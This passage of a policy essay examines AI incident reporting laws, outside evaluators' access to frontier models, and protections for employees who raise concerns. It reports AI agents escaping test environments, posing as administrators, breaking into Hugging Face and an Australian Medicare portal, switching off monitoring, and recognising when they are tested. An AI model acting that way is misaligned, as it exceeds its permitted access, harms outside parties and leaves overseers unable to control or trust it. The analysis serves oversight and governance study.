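All these admissions came within three months of OpenAI's announcement. The announcement probably prompted the other companies to search their own records, and it made admitting incidents easier, since none of them would be the first. Their admissions give some support to OpenAI's complaint that critics single it out. But outsiders know of no incident at the other three companies in which hundreds of agents attacked one target together.

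OpenAI and Anthropic both admitted that their own precautions had failed, and neither blamed only the model. In its August report, OpenAI listed the impossible tasks, the models' persistence and their messages to each other as causes, and promised more isolated tests, closer monitoring and clearer rules on who can stop a run. It disclosed much less publicly about the Medicare breach, saying little more in its September statement than that its models had taken actions it did not intend.

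### Whether the law required a report

SB 53's 15-day deadline applies only to a "critical safety incident", and the Hugging Face hack is a borderline case. It was a cyberattack without human oversight, which is one of the kinds of conduct the law targets, but nobody was hurt and, as far as anyone knows, the damage was far below $1 billion. It could therefore qualify only under the clause on deceiving the developer. That clause excludes tests designed to provoke deception and requires a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

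The agents passed themselves off as administrators on OpenAI's systems, which a prosecutor could call deception. OpenAI could answer that the agents exploited faulty software and deceived no person, and that it was running a test meant to bring out their hacking ability. But it had not designed the test to make them attack OpenAI itself. OpenAI called the event "unprecedented", so it would struggle to argue that the event showed no increase in risk. The hack arguably qualifies, but a careful lawyer could have advised OpenAI that it did not.

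If the incident qualifies and OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, the company had until 4 August to tell California. If New York's 72-hour rule had been in force, it would have required a report by 23 July. OpenAI told the public before either date, but in a blog post, which is not a report to the state. The public cannot check whether OpenAI also filed a report with California, because the state keeps these reports confidential.

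An official could also argue that OpenAI discovered a reportable incident on 5 July, when staff found that agents had taken over an internal system. New York's rule would then have required a report by 8 July, three days before the agents entered Hugging Face. California's deadline would have been 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, and an official who read a report the next day might have asked why.

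The Medicare breach almost certainly falls outside the definition, because it injured nobody and the agent got past the Australian government's controls, not OpenAI's. If the rules had applied, counting from 12 August, a report would have been due by 15 August in New York and 27 August in California. OpenAI emailed Australia on 10 September, after both deadlines. Even a report filed on time would have gone to American state officials, and these laws do not require them to pass it on to the system's owner.

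The European code of practice is broader because it also covers serious cybersecurity breaches. But the agents' posts on the German website don't fit cleanly into any of its categories, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. OpenAI had pointed out that no established rule covers misbehaviour that causes no security breach and no measurable harm. That was a fair point about the law, but OpenAI could have disclosed the posts even though no rule required it to.

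Legislators could close most of this gap by requiring developers to file a report, and tell the system's owner, whenever their model enters someone else's system without permission, whether or not anyone is hurt. A few officials could read the extra reports, even if all of OpenAI's 80 or so incidents qualified. The harder problem is that the deadlines in these laws run from discovery, so they don't limit how long a company takes to find a breach. OpenAI may have taken nearly twice as long to find the Medicare breach as to report it.

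### California's case against OpenAI

After the Hugging Face hack, 15 American states demanded that OpenAI preserve its evidence. A coalition of state attorneys general also asked the company to protect employees who reported harmful conduct and to stop the tests that led to the breach until it could show they were safe, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

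Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, announced a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). On 16 November, the state sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it oversees, OpenAI Group PBC, in San Francisco.

The state brought the case under two laws much older than SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law covers conduct that interferes with rights a whole community shares, and California courts have applied it to companies that promoted lead paint for use in homes. The state argues that OpenAI's tests endanger anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer.

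The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI deceived the public about its safeguards. According to the complaint, the company said it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, with robust monitoring and testing environments strong enough to stop models from breaking out. The complaint alleges that OpenAI knew its models could behave destructively and deceptively, removed their protections for testing, and then ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint, adds that OpenAI allegedly failed to build the continuous monitoring its own safety framework called for.

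The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. Johnson quotes the state as saying that the company handed over public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. This is only one side's account, and the state sued less than seven weeks after serving the September subpoena, a short time for a large company to collect records. OpenAI also gave investigators the figure of more than 80 incidents, which is among the most damaging facts in the complaint, but the state wants details of every incident the company knows about.

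OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major laboratory had identified. He also said that OpenAI had made a transparent effort to understand what went wrong, published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The other companies' admissions support his first point, but that point does not rebut the charge of deception, because a company can mislead people about a problem that its competitors share.

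The penalties may be small. The state seeks up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000. It could be far larger if the court counted every misleading statement or every customer who relied on one. The state also asks the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged practices and change how it tests models. The testing changes could matter much more to OpenAI than the penalties, since they might slow its research.

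### Punishing or rewarding companies that report

OpenAI's own August report contains much of what California needs to prove. OpenAI wrote that staff saw an alert on 27 June and let the test continue, that they found a serious compromise on 5 July, and that the tests resumed two days later. Outsiders could not have learned this from Hugging Face's records. Lawyers at other developers will have noticed, and may advise their companies to publish less after the next incident.

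The choice a company faces can be put in simple terms. Let *d* be what it loses by reporting an incident, *h* what it loses if it hides the incident and someone finds out, and *q* the chance that someone does. A company that cares only about these losses will report when

*d* < *q* × *h*.

Suppose someone discovers one hidden incident in five, and being caught costs the company $10 million. Hiding an incident then costs $2 million on average, so the company will stay silent if reporting it would cost $3 million in lawsuits and lost customers. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million adds only $200,000 to the average cost of hiding, a small amount for a large developer.

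Some incidents are much more likely to be discovered than others. Discovery was likely after the Hugging Face hack, because the victim had already called the police and was tracing the attacker. It was much less likely for the Medicare breach, which no Australian agency had noticed, and for a tip that a police website had marked as spam. Both companies deserve some credit for disclosing those cases, though they may also have feared a leak or an investigation. Outsiders cannot tell how many similar cases less scrupulous companies have kept secret.

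Leniency towards companies that report incidents would encourage more of them to do so, but it could also let them substitute disclosure for safety. A company could publish a frank account, be praised for its openness and run the same tests again. On 26 August, OpenAI promised tighter limits on internet access, but 25 days later an agent reached an outside chatbot. Boone reports that OpenAI also disclosed cases in which agents used inside the company could switch off monitoring. OpenAI's detection had improved, since it noticed the September escape within minutes instead of days. But a regulator that forgave every reported incident could not have required the company to make the remaining fixes.

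In 1994 the economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell described a partial solution, in which an enforcer charges those who confess slightly less than the average penalty they would face if they stayed silent. In the example above, a company that reported would pay just under $2 million. It would then prefer to report, and it would have nearly as much reason to prevent incidents, because each one would cost it almost as much as before. However, the enforcer must estimate the chance of discovery, which nobody can do well for AI incidents. The solution also works only if the government controls most of the cost of reporting. The government cannot stop frightened customers from leaving, and it can limit the cost of private lawsuits only if legislators restrict how plaintiffs can use the reports.

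The state can penalize a developer for the harm separately from how it reports that harm. A developer that promptly reports a break-in could still have to pay for the damage and be ordered to fix its tests, but avoid an extra fine. One that hides or misdescribes the break-in could face a penalty many times larger than California's current maximum. California is suing OpenAI both for unsafe testing and for misleading the public about it. If a court punished the company mainly for the misleading statements, other developers would have less reason to fear reporting honestly.

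### What aviation does

American aviation has separated reporting from punishment for 50 years. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard, after its crew misunderstood an instruction to approach the airport. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake about six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's pilots.

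The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 the FAA handed the reports to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. NASA's staff remove identifying details, study the reports and send out warnings. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it will usually waive the penalty for a pilot who reported the event to NASA within ten days. The waiver does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations.

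Pilots, controllers and others have since filed about two million reports, but the system's effect on safety is hard to establish. The risk of dying on an American airliner fell by roughly 80 percent in the decade to 2008, but better cockpit warnings, training and engines also contributed. NASA cautions that voluntary reports cannot be used to measure how often a problem occurs, because nobody knows how many people did not report it.

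In 2001 Denmark passed a law that protected air traffic controllers from punishment for the mistakes they reported, kept the reports confidential, and made it an offence not to report. Controllers filed about 15 reports in the year before the new system and more than 900 in its first year, according to Peter Majgaard Nørbjerg of Naviair, the Danish air traffic service. Almost all of the increase must have been events that controllers would previously have kept to themselves, because flying had not become 60 times more dangerous. Since the law also penalised controllers who did not report, the figures do not show how much protection would have achieved alone.

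Such a system would be useful to AI developers. If agents at one company escape their test environment, every other company running similar tests needs to know within days, but doesn't need to know which company it was. The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement could partly serve this purpose, but the Forum's members are competitors and the agreement does not cover every developer.

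The comparison with aviation is imperfect because NASA can keep one pilot among hundreds of thousands anonymous, but anyone in the AI industry could probably identify one of five to eight frontier developers from a description of its test. A developer also saves time and money by testing with weak safeguards, while a pilot who reports a mistake gains nothing commercially from it, so leniency is harder to justify for a whole company than for the engineer who noticed the problem.

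Aviation's leniency also does not extend to accidents. If a plane crashes, the operator must notify the National Transportation Safety Board at once, and the board's investigators can examine the wreckage and flight recorders whether or not the airline agrees. By the same logic, a developer might receive protection for reporting an agent that reached the internet and did nothing, but not for reporting one that broke into Hugging Face or an Australian government portal. No comparable American body has the legal right to examine an AI developer's logs after such a break-in, and California's attorney general has had to go to court to seek a full account.

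## Letting outsiders test models, and withdrawing that access

American and British officials have no general right to test a frontier model before its release or to inspect a developer's logs after an accident. They need the company's permission, as do private evaluators and academics who want more access than a customer gets. By September 2026, Britain's AISI had been testing new models by invitation for almost three years. That month, Anthropic withheld a new model from it, and the White House asked for more models to be withheld.

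### What each kind of access lets a tester conclude

Anyone with an account can test a released model. Getting it to write working malware proves that the model can do so and that its safeguards failed, but a failed attempt proves much less, because a more skilled attacker might get past the same safeguards.

The number of attempts also limits what testers can conclude from seeing no failures. If a tester runs a model *n* times without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. So 300 runs without a failure rule out a failure rate above 1 percent, but ruling out a rate above one in a million takes 3 million such runs. The result holds only for the kind of task tested.

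Testers learn more about what a model can do if the developer gives them a version with reduced safeguards, preferably before release. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with the usual safeguards against hacking switched off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. An ordinary customer, whose version of Claude has those safeguards, could not have found this. But the result is weak evidence of how often customers would see such behaviour. It also gives companies a fair reason to worry about outside testing, because AISI had deliberately left the model connected to the internet. This was AISI's standard practice at the time, but AISI has since changed it.

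Many frontier models write out their reasoning before they answer, but developers often show customers only a summary. A tester who can read the full text has a better chance of telling whether a model could not do a task or chose not to, and of noticing when a model behaved well because it recognised a test. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it found passages in which the model correctly guessed that METR was testing it. However, the reasoning is poor evidence if training has taught the model to leave things out, and a tester cannot tell from the text whether this has happened. METR therefore also asked OpenAI how it had trained the model, and had to trust the answers.

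To check such answers, an evaluator needs internal records and the chance to question staff. Records also contain rare events that no test is likely to reproduce. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found the first three of its break-ins by searching about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, its staff found a set that the search had missed, which led them to a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, so an outsider could not expect to find such incidents by running the model.

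### What the contracts let companies withhold

Evaluators usually sign a contract that sets out what they must keep secret and who has final approval over publication. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5. None of the four companies in METR's spring 2026 pilot had such a right of approval.

In October, METR reviewed part of Anthropic's latest risk report on weaker terms than in the pilot. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions after seeing its comments. An unused veto still matters because readers never hear about the reviews a company blocks, and evaluators who know about the veto may soften their criticism.

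METR had better terms for its next review, which covered a different section. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), Anthropic could redact non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended heavily on the missing material, so readers can at least judge how much the redactions matter.

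Anthropic has also begun to let evaluators work inside the company. On 15 October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access like an employee's. The team has six members and can publish its conclusions without a company veto, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Evaluators with this access can follow a model through training and question the people who build it. But Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards yet for what they should see or how they should report it. For now, each company settles these terms with its own evaluators.

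### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, that misaligned models posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July. It said that its models were unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that the misalignment it knew about would do little harm, and that it was very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour. It expected monitoring and other safeguards to limit much of the remaining harm. It also listed weaknesses in this argument, including that its models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

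Jurkovic and colleagues saw only the internal version of this report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their agreement about July therefore gives little reassurance about later, more capable models.

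The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have removed them to avoid helping attackers, but this made the public version more flattering. Readers still have to rely on METR's judgement of the examples, which is better than relying on Anthropic's because METR does not sell models.

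For the November review, Anthropic gave METR a private version of the risk report and extensive other internal data. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the commentator Brinsa (2026) compares what Anthropic wrote about this speed-up in public and in private. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's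 central estimate, which the company considered more likely too high than too low, but readers could not tell from it how close that estimate was to two.

### Who pays the evaluators

Good access does not help much if the evaluator is afraid of losing a client. Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their use of outside evaluators, and Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about the evaluators' independence and their science. Anthropic holds that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially.

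In September, however, Anthropic agreed to pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. Anthropic expects that it and Accenture will each invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture is large enough to survive the loss of one client, but it also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so a finding that frightened those businesses would hurt its other work. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic admitted in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. METR takes no money from developers but depends on them for access.

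An experiment in Gujarat, India, supports pooled funding. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three other economists gave about half of a group of factories auditors who were randomly assigned, paid from a central fund and subject to spot checks. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. The experiment made several changes at once, so the effect of the funding can't be separated from that of the spot checks. Remeasuring a chimney's emissions is also much easier than settling a disagreement about whether a model is misaligned.

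### How Britain lost early access and got it back

Taxpayers fund AISI, so it does not need developers' money, but it does need access to their models. On 9 September 2026, Ruberry reported fears in Britain that only the US government would get to review frontier AI, after Anthropic declined to submit its latest model, Mythos 5.1. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes Anthropic's announcement that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". Anthropic added that it was working with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners as quickly as possible.

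On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to hold new models back from AISI until American officials had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg the next day. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, describes the news as AISI's second blow in a month. A senior American official said that the White House wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models, that the developers were American companies, and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

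The White House dropped the request 17 days after Politico's report. On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that developers could again give Britain early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who had reportedly lobbied for the change, confirmed it the next day. According to Stan, Narayan was "very confident" that Britain could test the latest models but warned that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

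It is unclear how much of this Anthropic chose. It withheld Mythos 5.1 at least two weeks before the request became public. But if the official was right that the policy covered every new frontier model, Anthropic may already have been following it. Bloomberg also reported that earlier in the year the government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. If that order still applied in September, sharing Mythos 5.1 with British staff might have been illegal. Anthropic was also fighting the government in court over being designated a security risk, so refusing could have hurt the company.

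However, none of these reports describes the September request as legally binding. Anthropic and OpenAI could have refused it, or at least disclosed it, but the public learned of it from Politico. The reports establish what the White House asked of OpenAI, but not whether the company withheld a model it would otherwise have shared.

AISI was also waiting for a review that outsiders could not examine. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier models in August but decided not to publish it. Keeping the test questions secret is reasonable, but that does not justify hiding how long a review takes or who decides whether a model may go to an ally.

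### What Parliament and AISI said

British legislators had begun to question the voluntary system before they knew about the White House's request. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the Hugging Face hack (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). In the letter, she also objected that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, planned to keep chairing a public research agency while working as a lobbyist for Anthropic.

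The fullest criticism came on 18 November in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the Commons' cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. It lists ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. Four of these are that no law gives officials the power to obtain access to models, nobody independently verifies companies' safety claims, companies have no duty to report incidents, and officials cannot halt a model's deployment. The committee praised AISI's work as invaluable but noted that AISI is not a regulator. The committee also wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access to a model, or any action when AISI and the company disagree about whether the model is safe.

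AISI has been more reserved about its own position. Its director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in September that it did not have Anthropic's model. On 29 November, he and another director, Nate Burnikell, warned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI able to improve itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months" (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's abilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control it. They also said there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

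Burnham read part of the letter aloud to a parliamentary committee the next day. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four principles for an agreement among the G20 countries, which Britain will chair in 2027. One is that independent experts should be able to check whether developers are managing the risks. But Burnham only asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluation, and the announcement contains no plan to compel access.

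### Whether access should be compulsory

When access is voluntary, a company can refuse it for the model that would do worst, and a tester who needs access to the next model may hesitate to criticise this one. AISI published its alarming results on Mythos 5 on 4 August, and about a month later it did not receive Mythos 5.1. There is no good reason to suspect retaliation, because the American policy is enough to explain this, and Anthropic went on to investigate the Mythos 5 results and publish its findings alongside an independent report. But with a legal right to test, evaluators would never have to wonder whether they had lost access because of what they published.

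A law would also treat companies equally. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the current access rules as fragmented and set by the laboratories case by case. A developer that submits its models for testing risks delay and embarrassment that a competitor can avoid by refusing. Companies in other dangerous industries cannot refuse outside scrutiny. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would station independent examiners inside AI companies, modelled on federal oversight of large banks and nuclear power plants.

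The best argument for relying on companies' goodwill is that they have given testers help that a law might struggle to compel. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes work in 2025 for which OpenAI and Anthropic gave AISI and CAISI deep access to their systems. OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Together, the flaws let an attacker take over a session about half the time, and OpenAI fixed them within one working day. A statute can require a company to hand over a model, but it can't easily make engineers volunteer the weak points they are worried about. Companies would probably be more guarded with testers who could also fine them.

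Another difficulty for a British law is that companies based in the United States or China build most of the leading models. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a company could then launch there late or not at all. The law would have been little help in September. If the White House had turned its request into an order, Anthropic would have had to disobey one government or the other, and the US government has more ways to hurt the company.

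Cavanaugh and Camilleri therefore want AISI to depend less on early access. They suggest it help build a British industry of private evaluators and study neglected problems, such as how to trace the actions of AI agents. AISI also needs no permission to test models whose weights are public. In hacking tests, it found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as the leading closed models of four to seven months earlier. If American companies denied AISI access, it could still learn roughly what their models can do by testing open ones, but about half a year late. It would learn much less about how the companies' own models behave.

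The argument for compulsion is stronger in the United States, where the government has authority over most of the companies concerned. CAISI has no statutory authority and fewer than 200 staff, according to The Next Web. In May 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) urged President Trump to replace voluntary, developer-led oversight with structured checks before release. OpenAI also supports a stronger CAISI, but on the condition that state laws such as SB 53 are written into federal law, which would then override the states (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). Many state legislators would reject that condition.

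Lawmakers could combine the two approaches. A statute could guarantee government testers a few weeks' access to each new frontier model with its safeguards off, and leave deeper cooperation voluntary. Companies could no longer shut the testers out, and would still have reasons to help them.

### Researchers without an invitation

Most researchers who study AI models have no agreement with the developer and use an ordinary account, and the terms of use often forbid what they need to do. OpenAI's terms, for example, prohibit users from bypassing its safety measures, but researchers find out whether those measures work by trying to bypass them. The company can close the account of anyone who tries, and it usually cannot tell from the text alone whether a person asking for malware is a criminal or a researcher.

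Midjourney, which makes an image generator, banned the film artist Reid Southen after Southen showed that the program could produce near copies of frames from well-known films. In September 2024, OpenAI warned users who had tried to make its o1 model reveal its hidden reasoning. One of them, Marco Figueroa, who ran a Mozilla programme that pays people for finding flaws in AI systems, complained that the warning hindered safety research.

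In March 2024 Shayne Longpre and 22 colleagues, including Southen, proposed a remedy in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Companies would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and report what they find responsibly (a legal safe harbour), and not to close their accounts for this work (a technical one). Since a company might favour friendly researchers, the paper suggests letting independent bodies such as universities vet applicants, and giving anyone who loses an account a fair appeal. Hundreds of researchers and others signed an open letter in support.

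Companies can object that criminals would pose as researchers. Vetting would address much of this concern, because the company would know who held each protected account. The legal promise is even less risky, because a court could look at what the person had actually done. But vetting takes time and tends to exclude people without a university or employer behind them, which might have included Southen.

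A safe harbour offered by a company also cannot bind prosecutors or copyright owners. Supporters of AI research asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption from the law against breaking digital locks. The Office recommended against it in October 2024, reasoning that the researchers' difficulties came mostly from companies' control over accounts, which copyright law could not fix.

Since 2024, developers have mostly adopted narrower versions of the idea. Many already promised not to sue people who reported ordinary security flaws, such as a way to steal customers' data. In August 2024, Anthropic began offering up to $15,000 for methods that reliably defeat its safeguards, at first by invitation only. OpenAI ran a similar contest in 2025 for getting a model to answer dangerous questions about biology, but chose the participants and made them sign non-disclosure agreements. Google's reward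 programme for AI flaws, launched in October 2025, excludes attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs reward programmes for many companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that its clients may adopt.

A clause in the European code of practice comes closest to the full proposal. Developers that sign the code's safety chapter promise not to retaliate, by legal or technical means, against independent evaluators for assessing a model's systemic risks and publishing the results. The evaluators must avoid deliberate harm, leave users' confidential data alone and follow the company's published procedure for reporting flaws. Meta, which refused to sign the code, has made no such promise. The signatories set their own criteria for accepting evaluators, and their promise covers only the large-scale dangers that the AI Act calls systemic,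 so it would not protect an artist checking whether an image generator copies films.

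## Employees who speak, and contracts that stop them

Employees can read the training logs, the failed tests and the messages in which managers decided what to do about them, while outside evaluators see only what a developer agrees to show them. In October 2026, twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI that two of its employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face hack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, adds that the lawmakers' account came from *The New York Times* and that OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Congress.

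### Four ways to speak

An employee with a concern can raise it inside the company, report it to an authority, speak publicly under their own name, or talk anonymously to a reporter. The two people at OpenAI raised their concerns internally. This is often the quickest way to get a problem fixed, and it exposes no secrets, but the manager who hears the complaint may have caused the problem and can ignore it.

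American whistleblower laws mostly protect reports to managers and government officials. Officials can demand records and impose penalties, but they can do little about a danger that breaks no law.

Speaking publicly puts more pressure on a company but gives the employee much less legal protection. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. The speaker of New York's city council then asked Coxon to testify, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). A company cannot fire someone who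 has already left, but it may still have some control over their shares.

An anonymous source relies on the reporter to keep their name secret. California lets reporters refuse to name a source in court, but that does not stop an employer from searching its own systems to find the leaker.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign the company's exit papers. They contained a non-disparagement agreement, a lifelong promise not to criticise OpenAI. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts Kokotajlo's stake at nearly $2 million.

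William Saunders, another former OpenAI researcher, told a Senate hearing that people who signed also had to keep the agreement itself secret. They therefore could not explain their silence, and the public was likely to learn of the arrangement only from someone willing to risk the money. The threat also cost OpenAI very little, because staff who stayed silent only kept what they already owned.

The news site Vox reported the terms in May 2024. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the clause. Vox then published company documents that contained such a clause and Altman's signature. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity. It also released them from their promise not to criticise it, except where the company had made the same promise in return. The Information reports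 that whistleblowers also asked the SEC to investigate.

### Four requests, and what became of them

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. The four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. The signatories argued that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns to anyone but the companies. They said ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because those laws focus on illegal acts and many of the dangers were not yet regulated.

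They first asked companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements against people who raise concerns about risk, and to stop threatening their vested benefits. Companies have made more progress on this request than on the others. After OpenAI's retreat, Anthropic acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had contained such clauses, and released the people who had signed them. Meta still enforced such a clause in 2025, when it persuaded an arbitrator to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former executive, from promoting a critical memoir, though the book was mostly about Facebook rather than the dangers of AI. Much less is public about the terms at Google DeepMind and xAI.

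The second request was for a verifiably anonymous way to reach the company's board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a Berlin group that supports insiders, found in its *AI Companies* that in 2025 OpenAI was the only one of six developers to have published its policy, and that none published the outcomes of complaints. One company, which the group did not name, answered its campaign with a cease-and-desist letter. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), xAI and Anthropic said they had policies but kept them private. The Information reports that Anthropic has since taken steps similar to OpenAI's, and that OpenAI then updated its own policy. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lists AI safety as a subject for complaints and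 tells staff to report even if they are unsure whether something counts as misconduct.

California now requires every large developer to have an internal channel for anonymous reports, but it does not require the anonymity to be verifiable or the channel to include an independent organisation.

The signatories' third request was for a culture in which staff could criticise the company openly, as long as they protected trade secrets. By September 2026 OpenAI seemed to have such a culture, as two of its employees were speaking openly, but it dismissed them both three weeks later. Mikita Balesni, a researcher, had publicly put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10 percent. A colleague, Tomek Korbak, had written "I'm quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and was glad to be allowed to say so.

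The fourth request has made the least progress. The signatories asked companies not to punish people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. They accepted that staff should first use an adequate anonymous channel if one exists, and should not release secrets unnecessarily. American law still does not explicitly protect AI workers who publish such information.

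### Three dismissals

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI said that it had parted ways with three people who had mishandled sensitive information and broken company policy. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) names them as Balesni, Korbak and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI had reportedly checked their personal phones and found that disappearing messages were switched on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research.

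The three safety researchers OpenAI fired deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company. Korbak said OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face hack, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies to keep AI reasoning readable, and the three wrote that Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang reported accidentally opening an executive's email and telling the company within minutes. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

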